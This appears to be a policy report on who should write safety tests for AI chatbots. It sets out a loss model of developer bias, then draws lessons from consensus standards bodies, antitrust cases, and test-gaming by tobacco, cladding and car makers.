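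When b is large, the institute can do better by letting the developer decide but setting a public floor, a minimum strictness for any test. Suppose b and the floor are both 0.3. Whenever the right value is under 0.6, the developer would like to go below the floor and has to settle for 0.3. The right values in those cases run from 0 to 0.6, so the floor is at their midpoint, which is also the institute's best guess for them. This is why the best floor equals b. Those cases make up 60% of the total, and their average loss is 0.6²/12 = 0.03. In the other 40%, the test is too lax by 0.3, which gives a loss of 0.09. The overall average loss is 0.6 × 0.03 + 0.4 × 0.09 = 0.054. For any b up to a half, the formula is b² − 4b³/3.

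| Who decides | Loss if b = 0.05 | Loss if b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Institute, without help | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Institute, after the developer's advice | 0.016 | 0.083 |
| Developer | 0.0025 | 0.09 |
| Developer, above a floor set at b | 0.0023 | 0.054 |

In the model, it makes sense to let a developer write a test when the developer wants almost what the public wants and the public body knows little. The first condition depends on who suffers if the test is too easy. A developer whose chatbot leaks its customers' files will lose those customers, so b is probably small for a test of leaks. If a chatbot helps someone make a pathogen, most of the harm falls on people who have never dealt with the company, so b is likely to be larger. The value of b probably also varies between the tasks involved in writing a test. Developers may have a strong reason to want a generous pass mark but little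 reason to slant the choice of tricks to include.

### What the model leaves out

In practice nobody knows b, and a developer that wants a very lax test has good reason to appear reasonable. The institute can still set a floor, but may put it in the wrong place. If it assumes b is 0.05 and sets the floor there when b is really 0.3, the loss is about 0.068. If it sets the floor at 0.3 when b is really 0.05, the loss is about 0.011. Both are below the 0.083 from deciding blind, so even a badly placed floor can be worth having.

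The model also has only one expert. Developers with different weaknesses could correct each other, as the makers of A and B would on self-harm, and an institute could learn a lot from hearing them argue. Consulting more developers is likely to add less when they all want the same thing, as they do with the pass mark.

The institute in the model also does no research, although real institutes test AI models and hire specialists. When b is 0.05, an institute working alone would have to narrow the right strictness down to a range about 0.17 wide to do as well as it would by letting the developer decide. That may take a lot of research for a new kind of risk and fairly little for a familiar one. When b is 0.3, the institute does better by deciding for itself, even without research, than by letting the developer decide.

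Finally, squared losses make a test that is too strict as bad as one that is too lax by the same amount. That may be reasonable for tests of a chatbot's jokes, but for tests involving pathogens, laxness is surely worse, so the floor should be higher than the model suggests.

### Four ways to assign the writing

Thurnherr and colleagues approach the same choice without a formal model and describe four arrangements. A government institute can write the test itself, write it jointly with hired experts, or have third parties write it independently with grants from public bodies or AI companies. The developer can also write it, either voluntarily or because the law requires it.

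To decide who should write a test, Thurnherr and colleagues first ask who is able to, which depends on expertise, money, access to the model and sometimes security clearance. They then ask which of these candidates is suitable, based on how quickly each could produce a working test and how independent the writer needs to be, given how important it is to prevent the harm. If a candidate's interests differ from the public's, they ask whether a public body could tell if the test was faulty, and how long that would take.

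In their worked examples, who should write the test depends on the risk. They would have government bodies write tests of whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons, because the work may need classified information and deep access to the model. For tests of how far a model helps people by explaining information that is already public, they would instead fund several outside groups, and perhaps also require AI companies to write some tests that others can check. They would do the same for tests of whether outsiders can misuse a model for cyberattacks.

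A public body that can recognise and reject a faulty test has something like the floor in the model. Without that ability, requiring developers to write tests in effect lets them write whatever tests they like. Thurnherr and colleagues admit that many of their criteria rest on questions that researchers haven't studied enough, including how large the risks are.

### The case for developers

The argument for letting developers write the tests, as Thurnherr and colleagues set it out, is that AI companies stand to gain the most from advanced AI and so should bear most of the cost of testing it. Public agencies spend taxpayers' money cautiously and are slow to hire in new fields, while private firms take risks and attract specialists. If a danger is close and no test for it exists, whoever can write one fastest should do it. Finding out what a model can do may also take many rounds of trial and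 error on that model, in which case the person who designs the method needs about as much access as the person who later runs the test.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told a US Senate subcommittee that the science of testing AI "is in its infancy" and that it was hard to know what bad behaviour a system is capable of "without broadly deploying it to users". If he is right, outsiders can't easily replace the developers' user data. Some experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed also thought companies could sincerely want good rules, either because they care about public safety or because badly designed regulation is bad for business.

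These are strong reasons to have developers look for failures and propose questions. They are weaker reasons to let developers decide how many failures are acceptable, because knowing how a model fails isn't enough to decide how much harm the public should tolerate. As Thurnherr and colleagues point out, the argument about cost doesn't settle who should do the work.

### When a company's test passes for a standard

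Writing a test can also give a developer authority, which the model doesn't include. *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026) argues that AI companies and governments talk about evaluations as though they were standards. In other industries, people first agree on a standard and then test whether products meet it. In AI, the test often comes first and takes the standard's place. It then looks neutral, expert and widely applicable without the long process of reaching agreement that earns a standard its reputation.

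Abdu and Jacobs give the example of OpenAI, which describes itself as "leading the way in safety" and mentions its work on child protection, bias and elections. They say that creating an evaluation is taken as proof of the company's expertise, even though the people who know most about child protection may work elsewhere. Since there are many competing tests and little agreement on which is appropriate, a company can choose the ones that suit it.

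Some of this had come up two years earlier, when experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues complained that companies were setting the agenda by publishing their own safety policies and choosing their own measures of harm. One objected that companies treated demographic diversity in generated text and images as the "holy grail" of AI ethics, when it was a tiny part of the problem.

Abdu and Jacobs sometimes overstate their argument. They read Amodei's testimony as a case for delaying regulation, but in the passage they quote, he asks for money for measurement so that testing and auditing will work. They also say that developers of evaluations often create them in isolation, with little concern for conflicts of interest. That doesn't describe AILuminate's open working group. AI companies also aren't the only ones that make large claims for their tests. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit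 that runs AI benchmarks, calls them "both technical tools and diplomatic levers".

They don't think making evaluations more like standards would solve the problem, because industries have also shaped standards to serve their own interests. They want policymakers to ensure that meaningful standards come before evaluations, and that experts on the harm and the people affected by it have a say in both. For example, child protection specialists would decide how a chatbot must respond when a child mentions self-harm, and developers could then help write the questions that test whether it does.

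## How consensus standards bodies work and what their rules prevent

Abdu and Jacobs want people to agree on a standard before anyone writes the test. Engineers have worked that way for more than a century, and standards bodies have developed rules to stop a company from writing a standard to suit itself. The rules work well against some abuses, but two American cases showed how companies could get round them.

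### From boilers to consortia

In 1894 William Henry Merrill, an electrical engineer, set up a laboratory in Chicago to test electrical equipment for fire risk. Insurance companies paid for it, and it grew into Underwriters Laboratories, whose mark still appears on American appliances. Insurers were good sponsors for a safety test because they had to pay for fires that a lax test failed to prevent.

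In 1905 a steam boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. Massachusetts then wrote boiler rules and other states wrote different ones, so a boiler could be legal in one state and illegal in the next. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published a common code in 1915, and by the early 1980s 46 states had adopted it. Boiler explosions became much rarer in the decades after 1915. The code was probably a good part of the reason, but steel also improved, and states and insurers inspected boilers more.

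Boilers were a favourable case for industry standards. Explosions were hard to hide, and they were bad for the maker, the factory owner and the insurer as well as the workers. In the earlier model, b was probably small. Harm from a chatbot's advice is often harder to see and to trace to its developer.

National standards bodies followed in Britain in 1901, Germany in 1917 and the United States in 1918. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) began work in 1947. From the 1980s, companies increasingly set up their own consortia, especially in computing, and standards spread from machine parts to subjects such as environmental management and social responsibility. The historians JoAnne Yates and Craig Murphy describe this history in *Engineering Rules* (2019). *Bias baked in*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying,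 reports their argument that engineers' committees produced useful standards that the market would have taken much longer to reach and that governments seldom wanted to write.

MLCommons is a newer kind of consortium. A consortium can set its own rules on membership and voting, while older standards bodies that want official recognition usually have to follow rules set by others.

### From proposal to ballot

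In the United States, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits the organisations that write standards, and its *Essential Requirements* (ANSI, 2025) sets out the minimum procedure they must follow. An accredited body would have to follow it when writing, for example, a standard for testing how chatbots respond to users who mention self-harm.

The body first announces the project, and anyone affected has 30 days to comment. If someone objects that the standard would duplicate an existing one, the body has to organise a discussion of the objection within 90 days, but it can go ahead with the project whatever the outcome.

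The organisers then form the voting committee, which ANSI calls the consensus body. Anyone with a direct and material interest may take part, and the organisers can't charge undue fees or require voters to belong to a particular organisation. They sort members by interest and must consider at least three categories: producers, users and general interest. For a chatbot standard, AI developers would be producers, schools and hospitals might be users, and child protection charities might get their own category.

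The balance rule then limits each category's share of the seats. By ANSI's historical criteria, no category should hold more than a third of the seats on a committee that deals with safety, or a majority on other committees. But ANSI can approve a different formula, and a committee that is out of balance has to look for more members but can keep working. A separate rule forbids any category, company or person from dominating the process, but nobody has to check for dominance unless an interested party complains in writing.

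Once there is a draft, the body publishes it for comment. It must try to resolve every relevant objection and tell each objector in writing what it decided and why. Unresolved objections go back to the committee, whose members can change their votes after reading them. If the body changes the substance of the draft, it must invite comments on the change too.

Then the committee votes. Consensus means substantial agreement among the affected interests, which is more than a simple majority but not necessarily unanimity, and it requires an effort to resolve objections. ANSI lets each body set the exact threshold and gives an example in which more than half the members cast a ballot and at least two-thirds of those voting yes or no vote yes.

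Under that example, a small group can have more influence than its seats suggest. Take a 30-member committee with ten seats for AI developers, the most that the one-third limit allows. If only 16 members return ballots and none abstains, 11 yes votes are enough, so ten developers who all vote need one ally. They can also block a standard fairly easily. If everyone votes, the other 20 members have exactly enough votes to pass it, but if one of them abstains, it fails. The balance rule prevents developers from deciding alone, and how much further it limits them depends on how many of the other members vote.

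Someone who thinks the process was unfair can appeal, first to the body itself and then to ANSI. The right of appeal covers procedure, including whether the body gave a technical point a proper hearing, but doesn't guarantee a review of whether the technical decision was correct. ANSI's review board can refuse a standard that is against the public interest, but it mostly checks that the body followed its procedures. An approved standard lapses after five years unless the body revises or reaffirms it or gets an extension, so it can't stay approved indefinitely if its committee neglects it. By contrast, four of the five benchmark developers in Li and colleagues' interviews had left their tests alone.

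Under ANSI's rules, a standard can also require independent testing for safety reasons, but it can't name the laboratory that must do it or make people buy a proprietary product. A standard that made one company's secret benchmark the only acceptable test of a chatbot would probably break this rule.

### How private standards become public rules

Standards are voluntary unless someone with authority requires them. In Circular A-119, the White House's Office of Management and Budget directs federal agencies to use voluntary consensus standards instead of writing their own, unless this would be illegal or impractical. Congress put the main instruction into law in an act signed in March 1996. To count as a consensus body under the circular, an organisation needs openness, balance, due process, an appeals process and consensus, much as ANSI requires. Because agencies prefer standards from such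 bodies, the circular gives standards organisations a reason to have fair procedures.

Governments use private regulation in three ways, according to McAllister, a legal scholar. They adopt private standards into law, endorse an industry's self-regulation, or have third parties verify that companies comply. By the mid-1980s, at least 420 American organisations had issued some 32,000 private standards, and government regulations incorporated many of them, according to the *Brief of the United States and the Federal Trade Commission Amicus Curiae*, which the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission submitted to a federal appeals court. Roberts and Ziosi note that World Trade Organization members are also encouraged to base technical regulations on international standards, though the exceptions are broad.

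When a legislature adopts a standard, whoever controls its wording or interpretation can affect which products people may sell. Two companies exploited this in the 1970s and 1980s.

### Hydrolevel: an official answer used against a rival

A boiler can overheat or explode if its water runs low, so ASME's code required a device that cuts off the fuel when the water falls to the lowest visible part of the gauge. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. Its new rival, Hydrolevel, sold one with a time delay. In early 1971 Hydrolevel won over an important customer, the Brooklyn Union Gas Company.

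The US Supreme Court's *American Soc'y of Mechanical Eng'rs v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982) describes what followed. John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, who worked for a boiler insurance company. James and Hardin helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay met the code, and worded it to get the answer no.

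ASME's staff passed the letter to the subcommittee chairman, Hardin, as they normally did, so he answered a question he had helped to write. He treated the reply as "unofficial", so he didn't have to consult the rest of the subcommittee. An ASME employee signed it without checking and sent it on the society's letterhead. The reply warned that with a time delay there was no assurance that the water would stay above a dangerous level. The reasoning was faulty, because a device mounted high enough could wait a while and still cut the fuel in time. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen told customers that Hydrolevel's product failed the code.

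Hydrolevel found out months later and asked for a correction. James, by then the subcommittee's chairman, kept out of its discussion of the complaint but suggested a warning paragraph that went into the reply. The reply admitted that the code didn't forbid time delays, yet Hydrolevel still had trouble selling the device. In 1974, after a newspaper report, ASME investigated and concluded that all its officials had acted properly. It never discovered James's part in the letter, which came out when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1975. Hydrolevel sued, but before the trial it sold everything it owned, apart from the lawsuit, for salvage value.

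McDonnell & Miller's parent company and Hardin's employer settled, so the Supreme Court had to decide whether ASME should pay for what its volunteers had done. The justices ruled six to three that it should, even though ASME had neither approved the scheme nor gained from it. ASME had given Hardin the authority to speak in its name, and the harm came from the influence that name carried. Justice Harry Blackmun's majority opinion said bodies like ASME could be "rife with opportunities for anticompetitive activity". If a body were liable only for schemes it had approved, he argued, it would do best to know as little as possible about its volunteers. The ruling didn't cover honest interpretations that had reasonable support on safety grounds.

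Justice Lewis Powell, dissenting, noted that ASME answered 20,000 to 30,000 questions a year about the boiler code alone, and that one fraudulent reply had exposed the whole society to a potentially crippling penalty. His objection has some merit, since victims of antitrust violations can normally collect three times their losses. But only ASME could have required a second opinion before sending a reply.

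After a retrial on damages, the case ended with a payment of $4.75 million. ASME raised the minimum number of reviewers for each interpretation from two to five. It also started publishing its replies, told people they could appeal, and made staff and committee members sign a pledge to follow its conflict-of-interest guidelines.

In 2004 Congress reduced the antitrust risk to standards bodies by passing the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act. Under the act, courts weigh the benefits of a body's standards work against the harm to competition, and a body that has notified the authorities doesn't face triple damages (Baron and Larouche, 2019). The protection doesn't extend to companies that take part, so a company that acted today as McDonnell & Miller did would still be exposed to triple damages.

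A similar abuse could easily occur in AI testing. Suppose the maker of chatbot B chairs a group that answers questions about how to grade a test, and somebody asks whether a chatbot may ask a distressed user one question before giving a helpline number. If a competitor's chatbot, A, does this and B doesn't, answering "no" could turn thousands of A's responses into violations without any change to the hazards, prompts or pass mark.

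### Allied Tube: a packed meeting

In the second case, a company technically followed the rules. The National Electrical Code, which many states and cities routinely adopt into law, allowed steel pipes for electrical wiring. Indian Head, which made plastic pipes, proposed that the code allow them too. An expert panel of the National Fire Protection Association, which publishes the code, approved the proposal. It then needed only a simple majority of the members who attended the association's 1980 annual meeting.

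Allied Tube, America's largest producer of steel pipe for wiring, agreed with other steel companies and sales agents to fill the meeting with new members who would vote no, according to the US Supreme Court's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc* (1988). The Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission say Allied alone paid the membership fees and expenses of 155 people. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. It would have passed if five of Allied's recruits had stayed home. The association had more than 31,500 individual and group members, according to Casebriefs' *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc*, so less than 3% of them decided what many American electricians could install.

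Indian Head appealed to the association's board, lost, and went to court. A jury found that packing the meeting had "subverted" the association's consensus process and unreasonably restrained trade. It awarded $3.8 million, or $11.4 million after the usual trebling, but the trial judge threw the verdict out. American companies may jointly lobby the government for a law that hurts their competitors, and the judge thought the association was much like a legislature because so many governments adopt its code.

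The appeals court disagreed, and the US Supreme Court upheld its decision. The association was private, many of its members had reasons to want less competition, and the frequent adoption of its code into law didn't make it a legislature. Following the association's rules wasn't a defence by itself, because rules that let interested members bias a standard can't make the bias lawful. The decision applied to the harm the code did in the marketplace independently of its adoption into law, because insurers, inspectors and testing laboratories relied on it.

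None of this stops a company from arguing hard in committee. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission said in their brief that giving accurate technical information about the dangers of a rival's product would generally be lawful.

The code now recognises the plastic tubing, according to a handbook from Carlon, the tubing's manufacturer. The association now lets people vote at its technical meetings only if they joined at least 180 days earlier. This rule would have stopped a last-minute recruitment drive, though a company that planned ahead could still pay people to join.

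The weak point was the final vote, which was open to whoever turned up. An expert panel representing several interests had already approved the plastic. A working group that anyone can join, like the one that chose AILuminate's hazards, needs some protection against the same tactic, because open membership makes it easier for one company to send many people.

### What the rules leave open

Both lawsuits happened because a scheme had injured a competitor that could afford to sue. An easy test that suits every developer may injure no such competitor. If developers agreed to drop a section of a safety test, as in the earlier example, each user's loss of 60 cents would be too small to justify hiring a lawyer. So antitrust law is better at stopping one company from using a standard against another than at stopping an industry from setting lenient standards for itself.

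Rivalry between the tested companies and the testers can also lead to lawsuits. In September 2018 NSS Labs, which tested security software, sued the security firm CrowdStrike and others, alleging that they had conspired through an industry standards group to hold back its tests. The case, which Contreras (2019) cites in an article on balance requirements, ended without a trial. One question it raised was who has to prove whether a standards group's procedures were fair enough to earn the protection of the 2004 law. Baron and Larouche say the Department of Justice seemed to want the group to prove that its procedures were fair enough, but they see good reasons to make the accuser prove that the procedures were not.

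Contreras also observes that the law and scholarship on balanced representation mostly concern how standards are drafted, and less often how standards bodies make their own policies. A balanced committee can therefore work under an unbalanced board, which may decide matters such as who sees a hidden test set.

Counting committee seats by category misses some kinds of influence. A multinational can join the national standards body of each European country where it has a branch, and each body can send experts to a European committee. An unnamed expert told Corporate Europe Observatory about people from seven countries who raised their hands and made very similar points: "In fact, you realise they all have the same line manager." Under ANSI's rules, this might count as dominance by one organisation, but somebody would have to notice and complain. That is difficult when outsiders can't see who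 is taking part. Roberts and Ziosi found very little public data on who proposes and drafts standards at many institutions.

Consultants make it harder to tell whose interests are represented on a committee. ANSI classifies them by the employer or sponsor they represent, and committee members must disclose their funding so that the organisers can put them in the right category. In European AI standards work, consultants don't have to declare publicly whose interests they are paid to represent. Corporate Europe Observatory's sources suggested that large companies pay consultants to speak for them in countries where they have no office. A consultant could also have clients who pay for other work and never mention the standard.

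Whoever writes the first draft has an advantage that no voting rule removes. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standards work for years, said that drafting often begins with an empty page and a call for contributions, and "those who already have a policy can set the frame". A large AI developer will already have a policy on what its chatbot may say about self-harm, but a charity may not have one in a form a committee can use. Public comment comes too late to fully remove this advantage. ANSI lets a body treat comments that don't relate to the draft as proposals for a later standard, so a charity that asks to add a missing hazard could be told to wait for the next edition.

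*The New Global Rulers* (2011), by the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli, surveyed companies in several countries about their part in setting international product and accounting standards. It concluded that companies needed money and expertise to influence a standard, but that influence also depended on hearing about proposals early and having a national system that could present one position. European companies, which usually had a single national body behind them, tended to do better than American ones, whose many standards bodies competed with each other. The study relies largely on what companies said about their own influence, and it wasn't about safety tests. Still, it gives a public body a practical reason to join at the start, when the draft is still easy to change.

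Joining early is expensive, however. ANSI forbids undue financial barriers, but even when the fee is low, participants must pay for travel and for an expert's time over several years. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired the European committee on AI standards, told Corporate Europe Observatory that big companies typically have more resources than non-profit participants, even when the latter "mobilise everything they can". In the 30-member committee, each charity that can't send someone reduces the number of allies that developers need in a vote.

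Commercial interests can also slow a committee down. Timothy Simcoe (2012) found that the Internet Engineering Task Force, an open body that writes many of the internet's technical standards, slowed down between 1993 and 2003. He linked the delay to arguments over who would gain as the internet became commercial. He measured how long standards took, so the study can't show whether they got worse. Companies also share a reason to finish internet standards, which exist mainly to make products work together. They have less reason to hurry over a safety standard that will cost them money, and each developer can keep using its own test while the committee argues.

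## What happened when cigarette, cladding and car makers influenced their tests

Showing that a test is biased requires another measure of how the same products behave. Nobody has a good one for chatbots, but there is one for cigarettes, cladding and cars. Laboratories have tested cigarettes in ways closer to how people smoke them, a tower block has burned, and drivers have recorded how much fuel their cars use. In each industry, products did worse than their official results suggested. Tobacco companies largely wrote their test, cladding makers chose what to put on the test rig and which results to show people, and car makers used choices that the rules left open.

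### Cigarettes and the holes in the filter

Under the long-standing ISO method for measuring a cigarette's tar, a machine takes a two-second, 35-millilitre puff once a minute. Many filters have tiny holes that let in air and dilute the smoke. The machine leaves the holes open, but smokers' lips and fingers cover some of them, and smokers who get too little nicotine tend to puff harder. A company can therefore lower a cigarette's official tar figure by adding holes, even if smokers inhale nearly as much tar as before.

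ISO's tobacco committee, founded in 1968, took its methods mostly from CORESTA, a research organisation dominated by tobacco companies. Of the 52 people at the committee's 1995 meeting, only seven said they represented a national standards body. Its chair around 2000 had worked for Imperial Tobacco and had reportedly invented a type of ventilated filter. Company papers released through American lawsuits show that the industry valued this arrangement. In 1993 a Philip Morris employee wrote that the industry wholly controlled CORESTA and made up about 80% of the ISO committee. The employee advised doing the technical work in CORESTA and then getting ISO to endorse it.

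The choice of test method determined whether Marlboros sold in Europe measured above or below the EU's limit of 15 mg of tar per cigarette. According to another Philip Morris memo from 1993, the company saw the limit coming in 1988 and led a three-year project to harmonise test methods across 23 countries. The cigarettes had measured about 15.5 mg, but they measured about 14.5 mg under the new method, although according to the memo they hadn't changed.

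Competition between tobacco companies corrected one distortion in tar measurements. In the early 1980s British American Tobacco sold a cigarette called Barclay as having 1 mg of tar. Air reached its filter through channels that a smoker's lips blocked, and with the channels blocked it gave 5 mg. Philip Morris complained, and the two companies argued about it at ISO meetings for years. British American Tobacco replied, with some justification, that smokers get more tar from every ventilated cigarette than the testing machine does. In 1989 they agreed that CORESTA would write a new method for filters like Barclay's and keep the existing method for ordinary ventilated filters, which benefited both companies.

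The industry's defenders dispute parts of this history. In *The Development and Significance of Standards for Smoking-Machine Methodology* (2014), Baker, who worked for British American Tobacco, accuses critics of relying on a few highly selective quotations from company memos. The criticism has some merit, since an employee's boast about controlling a committee doesn't prove control. Also, no machine can copy every smoker, and regulators originally wanted only a ranking of brands. When the US Federal Trade Commission adopted a similar method in 1967, it said the purpose wasn't to measure what people inhale. But even a ranking is unreliable if some brands have more ventilation than others, and the Marlboro memo contains specific measurements, which are harder to explain away than a boast.

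In 2018 the Dutch public health institute RIVM repeated the measurements with the ventilation holes in the filters covered. DutchNews (2022) reports that tar was up to 26 times "the official norm". That almost certainly means 26 times a brand's own official reading, because 26 times the current EU limit of 10 mg would be 260 mg of tar, which is implausible for a cigarette that contains less than a gram of tobacco.

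A Dutch youth anti-smoking foundation and 14 other organisations then asked for action, and the case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union. *Filter cigarettes* (2022) held that the ISO method binds manufacturers but not the public, because the EU had never published it in its official journal. A Rotterdam court then gave the Dutch product safety authority six weeks to start making sure that cigarettes met the limits.

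The Dutch government appealed, although it agreed with the campaigners about the cigarettes. In a letter published in *Tabaksbeleid* (2023), part of the record of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, a minister called them "sjoemelsigaretten" (cheat cigarettes) and said that the tobacco industry had developed the test method. According to an earlier letter in the same record, the authority's enforcement would fail in later court cases without a firmer legal basis. In a further ruling in April 2026, the EU court held that ISO's standards remain the reference for cigarettes as long as people have effective access to them, and it limited the use of other methods, according to Génération Sans Tabac's *Cigarette emissions* (2026).

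*Analysis of six aromatic amines in the mainstream smoke of tobacco products* describes a stricter "intense" method that ISO published in 2018, which resembles one that the World Health Organization's laboratories use. The machine takes 55 millilitres every 30 seconds with all the holes blocked, so it draws about three times as much smoke per minute as the older method. The EU banned words such as "light" and "mild" from packs in 2003 and later removed the misleading tar figures too, but its legal limits still rely on the older method.

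### Cladding and the tests that buyers never saw

On 14 June 2017 a fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, and killed 72 people. Arconic had made the tower's cladding panels. Celotex had made most of the insulation behind them, and Kingspan had made a small amount of it. In its final report, published in September 2024, the Grenfell Tower Inquiry found that all three companies had misled the market about how their products behaved in a fire.

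Britain's full-scale fire test, BS 8414, exposes a mock wall more than eight metres high to a fire at its base while sensors record how quickly the heat climbs. The result applies only to the exact combination of panel, insulation, gaps and fixings tested. Whoever pays for the test chooses that combination, so a maker can influence the result without having any say over the standard.

Celotex's insulation failed this test in early 2014. The company added fire-resisting boards in critical positions for a second attempt a few months later, and the wall passed. The Building Research Establishment (BRE), which ran the test, was complicit, according to the inquiry, and its report left out the boards. Celotex cheated by hiding the boards, then marketed the insulation for buildings over 18 metres tall.

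Kingspan relied on a fire test that a wall containing its insulation passed in 2005, although it changed the insulation in 2006. Walls containing the new version performed disastrously in tests in 2007 and 2008, but Kingspan kept selling it. The company also claimed that one wall's pass made the insulation suitable for tall buildings in general, which a BS 8414 test can't show.

Arconic had test results showing that its panel burned much worse when folded into trays, called cassettes, than when riveted flat. It withheld the cassette results from the British Board of Agrément, whose certificates builders rely on. The riveted result may have been accurate, but it did not apply to Grenfell Tower, where the panels were cassettes.

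Manufacturers also influenced advice that looked official. Kingspan and Celotex obtained certificates from an association of council building inspectors. The certificates included false or misleading statements about where builders could use the insulation, and the inquiry criticised the association for failing to check them. The government's failure is harder to blame on the manufacturers. In 2001 it paid for tests in which panels like Grenfell's burned violently, but it kept the results confidential and didn't tighten its guidance. The inquiry described a poorly run department that gave one official too much freedom and too little supervision. Under the demanding definition of capture, which requires the industry to have caused the bad rule, the misleading certificates are a much stronger example than the government's guidance.

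All this came to light only after a fire led to an inquiry with the legal power to demand emails and test records. Before that, buyers could not compare the published passes with the failures, because the manufacturers owned the results. The BRE, once a government laboratory, was by then earning fees from the companies whose products it tested, and the inquiry concluded that it had put commercial interests ahead of rigour.

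In 2018 the government banned combustible materials in the outer walls of new blocks of flats over 18 metres tall. Makers of combustible insulation can no longer use a BS 8414 pass to get their products onto the walls of those buildings. The inquiry recommended that a single construction regulator issue product certificates and that manufacturers give it the full test history of each product. The government accepted most of the inquiry's recommendations but wouldn't let the regulator issue certificates, arguing that this would give it a conflict of interest.

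### Cars and the gap between laboratory and road

Until 2017 the EU measured cars' fuel use and carbon dioxide emissions in a laboratory with a procedure called the New European Driving Cycle. Carbon dioxide emissions rise in proportion to the fuel burned, so one test gives both figures. The procedure dates from the 1980s, and its designers didn't intend it for measuring fuel consumption, according to the ICCT (2016). The ICCT, or International Council on Clean Transportation, is a research organisation that spent years comparing official figures with what drivers actually used. The gap it measured is

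gap = (road emissions − official emissions) ÷ official emissions × 100%

The ICCT's *From Laboratory to Road* (2019), which combined 15 sources covering 1.3 million vehicles, found that new European cars in 2017 emitted on average 39% more CO2 on the road than their official figures, up from about 8% in 2001. At the 2017 average, a car with an official figure of 100 grams per kilometre emitted 139 on the road.

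The growth in the gap is more revealing than its size, because an unrealistic test that affected all cars equally would have produced a fairly steady gap. From 2009, the EU set emissions targets based on the laboratory results, so makers had more to gain from a low figure. One way to get a low figure was to choose tyres that roll easily. Before the laboratory test, engineers let a car roll to a stop on an outdoor track to measure the resistance from air and tyres, and the laboratory sets its rollers to match. With tyres that roll easily, the rollers resist less and the car burns less fuel in the laboratory.

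The ICCT's *From Laboratory to Road* (2014) said that manufacturers appeared to be taking advantage of flexibilities that the test procedure permitted, but that it didn't mean to incriminate them. *Mind the Gap 2016*, by the campaign group Transport & Environment, blamed carmakers for exploiting loopholes and expected the gap between official and real-world fuel consumption to reach 50% before 2020. That forecast looks too pessimistic, since the ICCT later found that the gap had stopped growing after 2015. Changes in driving habits and air conditioning use may also explain part of the earlier increase.

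Volkswagen's diesel scandal was separate from the fuel-use gap because it involved illegal software and a different pollutant. In 2015 the American environmental regulator announced that Volkswagen had installed software that recognised a laboratory test and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Carmakers were generally allowed to choose tyres that roll easily for fuel-use tests, and the gap would have grown even without software like Volkswagen's.

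From 2017, the EU replaced the procedure with a more realistic one, the Worldwide harmonised Light vehicles Test Procedure. Since 2021, every new car with an engine has also had to carry a meter that records its fuel use, so the EU can compare laboratory results with fuel use on the road. The European Commission published the first results in *Commission report under Article 12(3) of Regulation (EU) 2019/631* (2024). Petrol cars registered in 2021 emitted 23.7% more than their official figures, and diesel cars 18.1% more. The Commission concluded that the new procedure had about halved the gap. The sample covered only 7% of that year's cars, and those were heavier than average, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

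Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026), in *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values*, analysed meter readings from about 8 million cars. The average gap between official and real-world CO2 values was 18% for petrol and diesel cars registered in 2021 and 19% for those registered in 2023. Drivers' records on a German website showed a smaller gap, which rose from 11% to 12%. These increases are small, and the 2023 readings cover only 13% of that year's petrol and diesel cars, but makers may be learning how to get low results from the new test procedure, as they did with the old one.

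Plug-in hybrids, which combine a battery that the owner can charge with a petrol or diesel engine, have a far larger gap between official and real emissions. Their official figure depends on the utility factor, the share of driving that the test assumes is electric. Suppose a hybrid emits 150 grams per kilometre when running on its engine and nothing when running on its battery. If the test assumes 80% electric driving, the official figure is 30 grams. If the owner drives only 30% of the distance on electricity, the car emits 105 grams, 3.5 times as much.

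The Commission found that plug-in hybrids registered in 2021 actually emitted, on average, 3.5 times as much on the road as in the official test. Díaz and colleagues put the ratio at about five for 2023. In September 2026, T&E's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim* reported the newest EU data, in which hybrids registered in 2024 averaged 145 grams on the road and 24 in the test. The official figure had fallen by 15% in a year, while real emissions had risen by 5%.

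The EU planned to correct the utility factor in two steps, in 2025 and 2027. According to T&E, the carmakers' association ACEA has been lobbying to cancel the 2027 correction. Few car buyers will have heard of the utility factor, which is one assumption inside a test, but it matters a great deal. Díaz and colleagues estimate that average official emissions from new cars fell by 28% between 2018 and 2023, while real emissions fell by 15%. Excluding zero-emission cars, they estimate that official emissions fell by 16% and real emissions by 1%.

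The European Environment Agency now publishes results from 9.9 million cars and vans, reported by 58 manufacturers and 22 countries. Most of the data still come through the manufacturers, but a buyer or journalist can see how far off each official figure is.

### Crash tests that car makers didn't write

Insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American organisation that runs its own crash tests and publishes ratings for each car model. Like the insurers behind Underwriters Laboratories, they lose money when a test is too lax.

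For years IIHS tested frontal crashes by running 40% of a car's width into a barrier, and most models had earned the top rating, "good", for over a decade. But crashes that involved only the corner of a car, such as when it hits a tree, still made up nearly a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured people in the front seats, according to Insurance Journal (2012). The main front structure of many cars did little to absorb the impact in these crashes.

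In 2012 IIHS introduced the small-overlap test, in which 25% of a car's front end, on the driver's side, hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles an hour. Of the first 11 cars tested, all midsize luxury or near-luxury models, two were rated good, one acceptable, four marginal and four poor (Claims Journal, 2012). The poor ones included the Mercedes-Benz C-Class and the Audi A4, whose makers had the money and skill to do better. In 2013, 11 of 13 small SUVs were also rated marginal or poor.

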